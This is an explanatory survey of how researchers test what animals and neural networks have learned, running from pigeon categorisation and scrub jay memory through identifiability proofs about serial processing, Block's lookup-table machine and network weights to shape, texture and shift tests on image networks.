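2. For one group of pigeons, assign each class to its own key, so that all the cats belong to one key, all the flowers to another, and so on.
3. For another group, assign the photographs to the keys arbitrarily, with equal numbers of cats, flowers, cars and chairs for every key.
4. Train both groups with food for correct pecks, and compare how quickly they learn.

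The amount to memorise is the same in both tasks. If all the photographs looked equally different to pigeons, both groups should learn at the same rate. But if cats look alike to a pigeon, what it learns about one cat will carry over to others. This helps when all the cats are assigned to the same key, but causes mistakes when they are split among four keys. On days 37 to 40, the birds with real categories were right 79% of the time, compared with 44% for those with pseudo-categories.

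The difference rules out the explanation that the pigeons learned each picture separately, with no carry-over between pictures. The 44% is well above the 25% expected by chance, which shows that the birds also memorised some of the photographs.

A pigeon could easily get both scores from memory and resemblance, without knowing what a cat is. Suppose it has memorised a fraction *m* of the pictures, and for any other picture it pecks the key that goes with the most similar one. In the pseudo-category task that key is right about a quarter of the time, so accuracy is *m* + (1 − *m*)/4, which is 44% if *m* is about 25%. With the same memory, the pigeon would reach 79% on the real categories if, for the pictures it had not memorised, the most similar one came from the right class 72% of the time.

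Wasserman and colleagues also examined which mistakes the birds made. They divided the cats between two keys and the flowers between the other two, and used other pairs of classes in the same way. A pigeon shown a cat could peck any of three wrong keys, one of which was assigned to other cats. Random mistakes would fall on that key 33% of the time, but 56% of the birds' mistakes did. The pigeons confused members of a class with one another even though the training rewarded them for keeping the members apart.

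This is good evidence that the photographs in each class look similar to pigeons, but it does not establish that the birds have a concept linking the members apart from their appearance. In 1984 the psychologist Stephen Lea proposed a stricter criterion: an animal that learns something new about some members of a class should apply it to the others. Bhatt and Wasserman, in *Secondary generalization and categorization in pigeons*, trained pigeons on categories and then taught them new responses to some of the pictures. On the remaining 44 pictures, the birds' choices agreed better with the old responses than with the new ones, so they failed Lea's criterion.

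Pigeons can pass a test of this kind with simpler stimuli. Zentall and colleagues describe pigeons that learned to choose a circle after seeing either red or vertical lines, and a dot after seeing either green or horizontal lines. The birds then learned to choose blue after red and white after green. Most of them then chose blue after vertical lines and white after horizontal lines without being taught to. Red and vertical lines do not look alike, so the birds connected them through the shared response rather than by resemblance. The failure with photographs was therefore not due to a general inability to connect stimuli in this way.

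Experimenters still use arbitrary groups for comparison. *Visual Categorization*, a commentary on a study of monkeys by Zhang and colleagues, describes control tasks that assigned either single images or whole types of object to two meaningless sets. When whole types were assigned, every picture of an apple belonged to the same set, so resemblance between apples could help, but nothing connected apples with the other types in the set. The monkeys gradually learned both control tasks, though they did worse on them than on tasks with meaningful rules such as animate versus inanimate.

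### Same and different

Resemblance to remembered examples helps an animal much less when it must judge whether two pictured items are "same" or "different". Two apples look more like an apple next to some grapes than like two ducks, but the correct answer for both the apples and the ducks is "same". An animal that has learned the relation should apply it to two pictures it has never seen. Researchers have since given image networks this kind of test.

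Early experiments often failed to find transfer to new items in pigeons. Anthony Wright and his colleagues showed in 1988 that this could depend on the number of training items. They used matching to sample, in which the bird sees a picture and then has to choose the matching one from a pair. Pigeons trained with 152 pictures matched new ones as accurately as old ones, while those trained with two did no better than chance on new ones.

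Wright and Jeffrey Katz later measured the effect step by step with pairs of pictures. The correct response was to touch or peck the lower picture if the two were the same, or a white box if they were different. Training began with eight pictures, which make 64 ordered pairs, 8 of them same and 56 different. They then repeatedly doubled the number of pictures and tested transfer at most stages. They used each new test picture only once, so the animals could not learn the answers during the test.

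Transfer improved as the training set grew. Rhesus and capuchin monkeys did as well on new pictures as on old ones after training with 128 pictures, and pigeons did so after training with 256. Pigeons that had the same amount of training with only the original eight pictures never transferred, so the variety of examples made the difference, not just practice. A larger set also made memorisation less practical, because 256 pictures make 65,536 pairs, nearly 80 times the number of picture-response associations that Cook and colleagues estimated a pigeon could remember.

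The standard of equal performance on old and new pictures matters because an animal that is right 90% of the time with old pictures and 70% with new ones may have learned the relation imperfectly, or may be relying on partial resemblance to the training pictures. To make the second explanation less likely, Wright and Katz chose test pictures that looked unlike the training ones. They also found little or no correlation between transfer and people's ratings of how similar the pictures were, though pigeons may judge similarity differently.

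An animal can also pass a same-different test by using a shortcut. Michael Young and Wasserman trained pigeons with displays of sixteen small pictures, either all the same or all different. The pigeons learned the task, but as the experimenters reduced the number of pictures towards two, the birds fell to chance or answered "same" to everything. They seem to have responded to the amount of variety in the whole display. A display of two different pictures has little variety, even though the two differ as much as any two of the sixteen.

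A failure to transfer can also mislead. In a 1997 matching experiment, Wright trained pigeons with only three pictures (an apple, a duck and some grapes). Birds that had to peck the sample picture 20 times before choosing transferred fully to new pictures, while those that pecked it once or not at all did not transfer. The unsuccessful birds also failed with new arrangements of the same three pictures, which suggests that they had memorised each display as a whole. A tester who had required only one peck or none might have concluded that pigeons cannot match new pictures.

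### Scrub jays and "episodic-like" memory

In Hunter's delayed-reaction test, an animal has to remember one fact about an event, such as the side on which a light appeared. People usually remember more about an event. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term *episodic memory* in 1972 for memory of events in one's own past, as distinct from general knowledge. Western scrub jays hide food and return for it later. In 1998 Nicola Clayton, at the University of California, Davis, and Anthony Dickinson, at the University of Cambridge, tested whether the birds remember what they hid, where they hid it and how long ago.

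The jays hid peanuts and wax worms in different places in trays of sand. They prefer fresh worms to peanuts, but some of the birds had learned in earlier trials that worms are rotten after 124 hours. For other birds, the experimenters had always replaced old worms with fresh ones. Each jay hid one food, hid the other 120 hours later, and could search the trays four hours after that.

| Hidden first | Hidden 120 hours later | Age of worms at the search | Birds that had found old worms rotten | Birds that had always found fresh worms |
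|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanuts | Worms | 4 hours | Searched mainly for worms | Searched mainly for worms |
| Worms | Peanuts | 124 hours | Searched mainly for peanuts | Searched mainly for worms |

In the tests, Clayton and Dickinson removed the food and renewed the sand before the birds searched, so the jays could not see or smell what was there. The birds in the last column show that jays do not forget about worms after 124 hours, or automatically prefer the place they used most recently.

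Clayton and Dickinson called this memory "episodic-like" because the jays had met only a behavioural criterion about what, where and when. Tulving's idea of episodic memory had come to include the conscious experience of remembering, and there is no agreed way to detect that experience in an animal that cannot describe it.

One objection is that the jays did not need to know how long ago they had hidden anything. In both rows of the table, a bird that had learned to search the most recently used place would have behaved exactly as the birds with rotten worms did. The last column shows only that jays do not follow this rule without a reason to learn it. Clayton, Yu and Dickinson answered this objection in 2001 with birds that hid crickets and a food that keeps, then returned after one day or four. The jays looked for crickets after one day, when they were still fresh, but avoided them after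 four. They could not tell from the order of hiding which delay had passed. They might still have judged the delay by how faded the memory was, without placing the event at any particular time.

Another objection is that the birds had learned only the general fact that worms or crickets go bad. They clearly had learned this, but a bird cannot work out from it where it put the crickets or how old they are. In a further experiment, reported in 2003, jays hid crickets, then received new information about how fast crickets decay, and changed where they searched. They could not have done this if they had only marked each place as good or bad when they hid the food.

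An animal's failure on the test is hard to interpret because passing requires both the rule and the memory. Skov Rackette (2006) notes that the animal must remember two episodes and learn how a food's value changes over time. This complexity may have contributed to the failure of some similar tests with rats and monkeys, which also used rather long delays. Rats have passed under some conditions.

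Thomas Suddendorf and Janie Busby objected in 2003 that knowing what happened, where and when is not the same as remembering it. People know where and when they were born, but do not remember being born. Clayton and her colleagues replied that the jays learned the details from a single experience of their own, remembered them together and used them flexibly, whereas people learn about their births from others. This answers the comparison with birth but leaves open whether the jays have a conscious experience of remembering, because a jay that relived hiding a cricket could search in the same places as one that only retained the facts about it.

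## Proofs about whether behaviour determines internal structure, 1971 to 2025

Moore showed in 1956 that some differences between machines never appear in their outputs. From the 1970s, psychologists and philosophers argued that theories of the mind face the same problem. Mathematicians later proved a seemingly opposite result, that the outputs of certain neural networks determine almost everything about their weights.

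### Comparing items one at a time or all at once

In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list and timed how long they took to decide whether a test item was on it. The time rose in a nearly straight line with the length of the list. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test item with the remembered ones serially, one after another. The alternative is parallel processing, in which all comparisons run at once.

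James Townsend, in *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes* (1971), examined how well experiments can distinguish parallel from serial processing. He found that each can produce the same response times as the other. Suppose there are two items, each comparison takes 40 milliseconds on average, and its chance of finishing in the next millisecond doesn't depend on how long it has been running. A serial system picks one item at random, finishes it in 40 milliseconds on average, and then takes another 40 on average to finish the other.

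A parallel system might divide a fixed capacity between the two items. Each comparison then runs at half speed and would take 80 milliseconds on average if it stayed at that speed. Since either may finish first, the average wait for the first to finish is 40 milliseconds. The remaining comparison then gets the whole capacity and takes another 40 on average.

The two systems have the same distribution of finishing times, not just the same averages. In both, the wait for the first item exceeds *t* milliseconds with probability e<sup>−*t*/40</sup>, the wait between the first and the second has the same distribution, and either item is equally likely to finish first. Each system has a 59% chance of finishing both items within 80 milliseconds. The table extends the example to longer lists.

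| Items | Serial | Parallel, every item at full speed | Parallel, items share a fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 60 ms | 80 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 73 ms | 120 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 83 ms | 160 ms |

Sternberg's straight line ruled out parallel systems like the one in the third column, whose times level off, but not those in the last column. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) complained that psychologists still treated a rising line as a sign of serial processing. He argued that a rising line shows only that capacity is limited, while a flat one can be strong evidence for parallel processing. Some researchers defended the serial reading as simpler. Townsend replied that simplicity is hard to measure, and that a convention of calling something serial soon becomes accepted as fact.

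Townsend recommended experiments that slow down one process at a time. Suppose a task has two processes that each normally take exactly 40 milliseconds, and the experimenter can lengthen either or both to 60. A serial system takes 80 milliseconds with no delay, 100 with one and 120 with both. A parallel system that runs both processes at full speed and waits for both before responding takes 40, 60 and 60, because the two delays overlap. He reports that with independent parallel processes of this kind, the two delays together always add less than their sum to the response time.

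The method assumes that each delay affects only one process. If the processes share a fixed capacity, extra work for one also slows the other, and the times are again 80, 100 and 120. In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) still called the two kinds of system "shockingly hard to tell apart". They advise experimenters to consider three other properties at the same time: capacity, whether the processes depend on one another, and when the system stops.

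### Anderson's translation between pictures and statements

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about how the mind represents an imagined object. Some thought it uses something like a picture, and others thought it uses abstract statements, or propositions, such as a list of the object's lines and the angles between them. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not show which side was right.

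He divided a theory into three processes. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal state, T transforms that state into another, and D turns the result into a response. To build a rival theory with a different kind of internal state, take a translation *f* that gives every old state its own new state, and that a computer can reverse. Then define the rival's processes as follows:

1. E\* encodes the stimulus as before and translates the result, so E\*(S) = *f*(E(S)).
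2. T\* translates the new state back, applies T, and translates the result forward again.
3. D\* translates the final state back and applies D.

Each backward translation undoes the forward translation just before it, so D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus. The rival gives the same response through corresponding steps, much as two of Moore's machines may differ only in the names of their states.

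Anderson's example is an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind turns a grid of filled and empty cells a little at a time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. In the rival theory, the mind keeps a list of lines and their angles to the letter's axis, and changes those angles a little at a time. If a letter is tilted by 120 degrees and each step covers 10 degrees and takes 20 milliseconds, turning it upright takes 240 milliseconds in either theory.

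To explain why a larger tilt takes longer, the picture theory also has to assume that the turning is gradual, because a computer can turn a grid by 180 degrees as easily as by one. Anderson made the same point about Stephen Kosslyn's finding that people take longer to check a detail of an object if they imagine the object small. Picture theorists explain this by assuming that mental pictures have a coarse grain, and their opponents by assuming that people activate fewer statements for a small object, but neither assumption follows from the format.

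Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One fallacy he listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. This objection limits how widely the theorem applies. Suppose that in one theory people store a picture of a square and a circle, and in another they store only the statement that the square is on the left. The distance between the shapes cannot be recovered from the statement. If people's answers depend on that distance, the second theory is wrong. Anderson had excluded such pairs by requiring the rival theory to preserve every distinction made in the original. He thought that a full set of statements could do this for any picture.

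Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model is as credible as an image model merely because it can account for the data behind the image model. Zenon Pylyshyn, himself a critic of mental pictures, rejected Anderson's conclusion too in a 1979 reply. He thought a model should explain the results, and that matching them was too weak a test.

The construction shows why matching may be too weak. If T\* can work only by turning the list of lines back into a grid, rotating the grid and making a new list, then the supposed rival contains a picture. It also has to complete all three steps in the time the original needs for T alone. Anderson acknowledged that a rival of this sort would lose on simplicity, but pointed out that changing the angles directly avoids the conversion to a grid and back.

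Anderson's argument still holds against claims about format alone. A claim that combines a format with definite processes makes predictions, and if these fail, every translation of the claim into another format fails too. Experiments can also show which distinctions a system retains, as Nerode's classes of histories do, because every rival account that fits the behaviour has to retain them too. Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological data, which he thought unlikely, but an experimenter can at least read a trained network's internal states directly.

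### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used an imaginary machine to attack a definition of intelligence. The definition came from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On the version Block considered, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His machine has this capacity for an hour:

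1. Programmers list every conversation that somebody could type in an hour, and keep those in which the second speaker's remarks are sensible.
2. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

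A programmer thought of every clever reply in advance, so Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He answered the objection that he was giving "intelligence" a new meaning with a story about a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. The man does this by copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who learns this stops regarding the games as evidence of the man's intelligence, so the ordinary use of the word does depend partly on how a performance comes about. Block admitted that he could not say what kind of processing intelligence requires, only that looking up conversations is not enough.

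Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the lookup-table machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) points out that programmers need not build the table by imagining conversations. If somebody had a program that modelled a human mind, automatic rules could turn it into a table of its replies. McDermott thinks people should grant the table whatever mental states they grant the program. Block could answer that, however the table was made, all the thinking was finished before the judge typed anything.

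A definition has to hold in every possible case, so one imaginary machine can refute it, however large the machine is. But someone who treats a conversation as evidence about a system needs to know whether a table could really have produced it. Block supposed that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> strings of sentences.

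A smaller version stores a single reply to each remark the judge might make. With 50 remarks from the judge, it still needs about 10<sup>750</sup> entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. With one entry per atom, the machine could answer five remarks, which take 10<sup>75</sup> entries, but not six, which would take 10<sup>90</sup>. If the judge had only a million possible remarks each time, the machine would run out of atoms at the fourteenth.

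In a more detailed estimate, McDermott allowed the judge up to 500 characters per remark, mostly in common words, and calculated 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> possible remarks. Over 50 exchanges that comes to about 10<sup>18,376</sup> conversations, although he gives 10<sup>17,500</sup>, apparently because of a multiplication error.

Block replied that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. He also suggested that programmers could shrink the table with tricks. McDermott objected that a table with enough tricks is no longer a table. If the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, the full table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might give. A program that stores the name in one place needs only one branch, but it then uses information from the conversation instead of retrieving a finished conversation.

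Block described another machine that avoids the explosion in size. It computes the movements of all the particles in a person's body, and so types whatever that person would type. It can run for another hour just by solving the same equations again. But it is much less obvious that this machine lacks intelligence, because it simulates everything that happens in the person's brain.

A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, which is too few to list a separate reply to each of Block's 10<sup>15</sup> opening sentences. A complete list therefore cannot explain sensible replies to whatever a tester types, though a mixture of stored passages and ways of adapting them might. If the test is a published set of 1,000 questions, however, a list of 1,000 answers is enough, so retrieval is a serious rival explanation.

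### Networks whose outputs fix their weights

The results look very different if the tester knows what kind of system is producing the outputs. Consider a network with one input, *x*, and two internal units:

*y* = 3 tanh(2*x* + 1) + 5 tanh(*x* − 1)

Tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Each unit has an input weight, a threshold term and an output weight. For the first unit, these are 2, 1 and 3. Several other sets of numbers produce the same output for every *x*.

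| Version | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 3 | 1, −1, 5 |
| Units swapped | 1, −1, 5 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Signs of the first unit reversed | −2, −1, −3 | 1, −1, 5 |
| Signs of both units reversed | −2, −1, −3 | −1, 1, −5 |

Swapping the two units only changes the order of a sum. Reversing the signs of all three of a unit's parameters leaves the output unchanged because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). The two orders and four sign combinations give eight equivalent networks. With ten units there are about 3.7 billion.

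In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that these are the only ambiguities for networks with one layer of such units, if the network has no redundant parts. A unit with an output weight of zero is redundant, for example, and its other weights could be anything. Two units with the same input weight and threshold are also redundant, because only the sum of their output weights matters. Output weights of 3 and 5 would produce the same behaviour as 1 and 7. Sussmann's condition is similar to Moore's requirement that a machine be reduced.

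One way to show how outputs can determine weights is to extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Tanh becomes infinite at some complex inputs. In the example, the first unit produces a column of these points at real part −0.5, spaced π/2 apart, and the second produces a column at real part 1, spaced π apart. Dividing π by the spacing gives the input weight, 2 or 1, apart from its sign. The column's position then gives the threshold, and how steeply the function grows near each point gives the output weight. Only the order of the units and the signs remain undetermined.

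Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, used infinities of this kind to prove a similar theorem for networks with any number of layers. The complete output function determines the number of layers, the number of units in each, the weights and the thresholds, up to the same swaps and sign changes. He had to exclude special cases, such as a network whose weights are all zero, because its output is constant however many layers it has.

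Other mathematicians proved related results for different families of networks. Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, studied networks that feed their activity back into themselves, so earlier inputs affect the present output. *On the equivalence of two-layered perceptrons with binary neurons* covers units that are either on or off, like Rosenblatt's, when the inputs far outnumber the internal units. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2022), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, studied networks that use a family of S-shaped curves.

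The symmetries depend on the type of unit. Many modern networks use units that pass on a positive signal unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling such a unit's input weights and threshold and halving its output weight leaves the output unchanged. The same change to a tanh unit would alter the output, because tanh(2*z*) is not twice tanh(*z*).

These theorems assume that the complete output function is known, and do not by themselves give a practical way to obtain the weights. Researchers later recovered the parameters of some small networks by choosing inputs and recording the outputs.

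### Why the two sets of results do not conflict

Anderson and Block allowed the rival system to work in any way, while Sussmann and Fefferman compared only networks of a known type. Suppose a computer runs the two-unit network with inputs stored in 16 bits. The input then has only 65,536 possible values, so a table listing the output for each would behave identically. Fefferman's theorem does not rule out the table, because the table is not a network of the type he considered. To use the theorem, a tester needs some other reason to believe that the system is such a network. Developers usually know what type of network they trained, but Hunter and Klüver had no such knowledge of their animals.

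The theorems also require exact outputs, and a small error can hide the difference between two networks. If the second unit in the example had an output weight of 0.000001 instead of 5, any change to its input weight and threshold would alter *y* by less than 0.000002. The exact function would still determine both numbers, but one could learn almost nothing about them from measurements accurate to five decimal places.

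### Language models with close outputs and different representations

The same question about accuracy arises for language models. A language model represents the text so far internally as a vector (a list of numbers), and it has another vector for each possible next word. It scores a word by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. The word's probability is proportional to e raised to its score.

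If two models of this type give exactly the same probabilities for a sufficiently varied set of texts and words, their representations differ by at most a linear transformation, such as rotating or stretching all the text vectors. This ambiguity is unavoidable because a matching change to the word vectors can cancel the transformation.

Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close while their representations are dissimilar. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*p*′) over all the words, where *p* and *p*′ are the two models' probabilities for a word. It is zero only if the models agree exactly. In their construction, the word vectors become longer and longer, so that both models give almost all the probability to the same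 word.

A small example shows how this can happen. Models A and B each have vectors for five texts, numbered 0 to 4, and the correct next word for each text has the same number as the text. The word vectors lie in a plane. Each text's vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the vector for its correct next word.

| Word | Direction in model A | Direction in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
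| 1 | 72° | 144° |
| 2 | 144° | 288° |
| 3 | 216° | 72° |
| 4 | 288° | 216° |

If the word vectors have length 10, both models give the right word a probability of 99.8%, and the divergence is about 0.02. With length 20, the probability rises to 99.9998% and the divergence falls to about 0.00004. But the two models' arrangements of the texts differ as much as before. The neighbours of text 0 are texts 1 and 4 in model A, and texts 2 and 3 in model B. The best linear transformation of A's text vectors predicts B's no better than always guessing the average of B's vectors.

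This is compatible with the result for exact probabilities, because the models give different probabilities to the wrong words. After text 0, model A gives nearly all the remaining probability to words 1 and 4, and model B gives it to words 2 and 3. This difference barely affects the divergence, which weights each word by its probability. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a stricter distance based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and proved that models that are close by this measure have similar representations.

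How much a tester can learn about models A and B depends on what the tester can observe. With word vectors of length 20, a tester who sees only the models' output words will see a wrong one about once in 500,000 attempts, but one who can read the log probabilities can tell the models apart with a single text. After text 0, the log probability of word 1 is −13.8 in model A and −36.2 in model B.

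## Shape and invariance tests on image networks, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. The contest required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and AlexNet had learned to do this from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Similar networks soon replaced most other methods of recognising objects. But nobody could tell from the weights whether a network recognised a dog by its shape, its fur or the lawn it stood on, so researchers tested image networks much as psychologists had tested rats and pigeons. Networks are easier to test than animals because they can classify thousands of pictures with their weights fixed, so they learn nothing from the test.

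### Networks that fit random labels

The simplest alternative to learning a category is memorising the training pictures. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* that image networks have ample capacity to do this. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. The networks still learned to give the assigned label to practically every training picture. They also learned random labels for pictures of pure noise. On new photographs, a network trained with random labels was right about 10% of the time, which is no better than chance.

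A network can learn random labels only by memorising the label of each picture, as Wasserman's pigeons had to do with pseudo-categories. The pigeons reached 44% accuracy and the networks reached 100%. Storing one of ten possible labels takes log<sub>2</sub>10, or about 3.3 bits, so the labels for all 50,000 pictures take about 166,000 bits. One of the networks had around 1.6 million weights of 32 bits each, which gives it more than 300 times that many bits.

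A perfect score on the training pictures is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a category. When trained with the correct labels, the same kind of network classified more than 85% of new photographs correctly, which it could not have done by only storing exact copies of the training pictures. That score does not show whether the network compares new pictures with training pictures, uses a local cue, or detects the shape of the whole object.

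### Shared weights and small shifts

Most image networks of this period were convolutional. Each unit takes its input from a small patch of the picture, perhaps three pixels by three, and the network applies the same set of weights to every patch. The results form a map of where a feature appears in the picture. This solves a problem that Rosenblatt's perceptron had, because the network can detect a feature on the right after learning it on the left.

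If the picture shifts, the map shifts with it. This property, called *equivariance*, differs from invariance because the map changes. To get the same answer for every position, a later step has to discard the position, for example by adding up the whole map. Many networks instead give each position in the last map its own weights. Most also keep only every second value at several stages to save computation, which can make a feature disappear when it moves by one pixel.

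Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give an example with two pictures, each a row of seven values, where a feature is in the fourth place in one and the third in the other. The network blurs the row, keeps every second value, and then passes on only values above 5.

| Step | Feature in fourth place | Feature in third place |
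|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Values above 5 only | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |

Without the blurring, the feature in the fourth place would already vanish when the network skipped every second value. The blurring keeps the two totals equal, at 8 each, but the threshold then makes them 0 and 6. Because of the successive reductions in one large network, only shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels in each direction, or one shift in 3,600, are sure to leave the result unchanged.

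Azulay and Weiss measured the effect by showing six networks 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, then moving or enlarging each picture by a single pixel, a change that people cannot see. For one version of ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, the top prediction changed for 14% of pictures when they were cropped as is usual in training, and for 29% when they were shrunk and placed on a black background. Near-ties, such as between two breeds of dog, could explain some of these changes but are unlikely to explain all of them, because on the black background the probability of the original top prediction moved by nine percentage points on average.

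The networks were trained on randomly shifted crops, so they could have learned that position does not matter. Azulay and Weiss think they learned this only for typical photographs. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, for example, are close-ups with the face in the middle. Shifting a test picture by one pixel almost never changed the answer if the picture closely resembled some training pictures, but changed it up to about 30% of the time if the picture did not. The networks tolerated small shifts in familiar pictures, much as a pigeon with a good memory for examples might.

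A small network that never skipped values was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as an ordinary one, but the design takes too much computation for large images. Blurring before each reduction in resolution helped only somewhat. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that later networks were still not robust to small, realistic changes of this kind.

### How a network learns to ignore position

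A picture shifted by one pixel still mostly overlaps the original. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, used much larger shifts. They trained networks to recognise objects 50 pixels wide at the left edge of a canvas 224 pixels wide, then tested them on the same objects all over the canvas. Most of the test positions shared no pixels with the training position, as Rosenblatt's pure generalization requires.

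Most networks that started from random weights recognised the objects only near where they had learned them. Networks first trained to classify ImageNet photographs did far better. VGG16, a 16-layer network, learned 26 handwritten letters at the left edge of the canvas. Its accuracy over the whole canvas was then about 5% if it had started from random weights and 84% if it had first been trained on ImageNet. Chance was 3.8%.

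Networks trained on ImageNet had seen objects all over the canvas. Biscione and Bowers tested whether seeing any object in a given place was enough for a network to recognise other objects there. They divided the canvas into nine areas and trained a network on 18 letters, each of which appeared in only one area. Although the network had seen letters in every area, it recognised each letter only in its own. It needed to see the same objects in many places. With that training, even simple pictures of digits or clothes could give it a tolerance to changes in position that carried over to new objects.

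Further training could damage this tolerance. Some networks learned to recognise objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy, but when they were then trained further on the same objects at the left edge only, their accuracy over the whole canvas fell to about 80%. A tester who saw only the final result might conclude that these networks had never learned to ignore position. Biscione and Bowers avoided that mistake by comparing the networks' internal activity for moved copies of an object before and after the extra training. They also subtracted the similarity between different objects, because some untrained networks responded to everything in nearly the same way and would otherwise have seemed perfectly invariant.

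### Texture against shape

The networks' tolerance of movement gives little evidence of what they recognise in the object. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on photographs predicted people's judgements of shape without being trained to do so. Later experiments that separated shape from the cues that normally accompany it produced quite different results.

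Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased towards Texture*, used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50's 22% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures matched the shape 81% of the time. The first network's preference for texture had therefore come largely from its training pictures, in which texture was a reliable cue.

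The percentages leave out answers that match neither cue, and these can be the majority. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled each of 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The first choice of VGG-19, a 19-layer network, matched the shape for five pictures, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. Its first choice was also wrong for all 40 outline drawings it was shown, although people recognised them easily.

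It did better with plain black silhouettes, half of which had the correct name among its first five choices. Baker and colleagues suspected that it was using short stretches of the edge, such as the claw of a hammer. They took six silhouettes that it could name and altered them in two ways:

| Change to the silhouettes | VGG-19, correct name in first five choices | People, correct name after one second |
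|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Saw-toothed edges added | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The rearranged figures are strong evidence that the network did not need the overall shape, at least for these few objects. The saw-toothed figures are harder to interpret because the teeth remove the original edges but also add a texture. The network often labelled these figures as curly-haired dogs, so it may have failed because the teeth looked like fur.

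Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 review of shortcuts places such results in a wider pattern. In one case, a network seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied partly on a metal token in the picture that showed which hospital had taken it. The token helped predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others. The review recommends testing networks on pictures in which the usual cues no longer occur together.

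### Squares made of curves and circles made of corners

Baker, Lu and colleagues, in *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), applied that idea to squares and circles. They took AlexNet, a network already trained to classify photographs, and retrained it on outlines of squares and circles in many sizes and positions. It misclassified at most 1.7% of new outlines of the same sort. They then showed it eight figures whose overall outline conflicted with their local edges. Four were squares with sides made of small half-circles, and four were circles made of small right-angled corners.

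The network called all four squares "circle" and the two larger circles "square". It gave the answer that matched the outline only for the two smaller circles, possibly because their corners were too small for it to detect. So it had not learned the rule of four equal sides, despite its almost perfect score. It wasn't using the corner rule either, since it still answered "square" when the experimenters removed the corners from an ordinary square, and straight edges seem to have been enough for that answer.

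Like the rats that compared brightness, the network might have been able to use the outline but did not need to, because local edges had always given the right answer in training. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem. They therefore retrained the network on squares and circles made of straight lines, squiggles, clouds or stars, so that the small parts no longer indicated the answer. The retrained network classified six of the eight figures by their outline.

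To check this apparent success, Baker and colleagues took the four figures on which the network had changed its answer and broke them into separate pieces, which destroyed the square or circle. The network gave the same answers with the same confidence. They also made a circle from fewer and larger corners, and the network classified it as a square. The training had apparently led the network to rely on longer stretches of the edge, over which small squiggles average out, but still not on how those stretches fit together.

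In another test, short lines, each at a random angle, were arranged along the outline of an invisible square or circle. The network answered correctly for 1,350 of 1,369 circles but only 59 of 1,369 squares, so it called nearly everything a circle. Its overall accuracy was 51%. Baker and colleagues report 59.3%, apparently because they divided by 2,378 pictures instead of 2,738.

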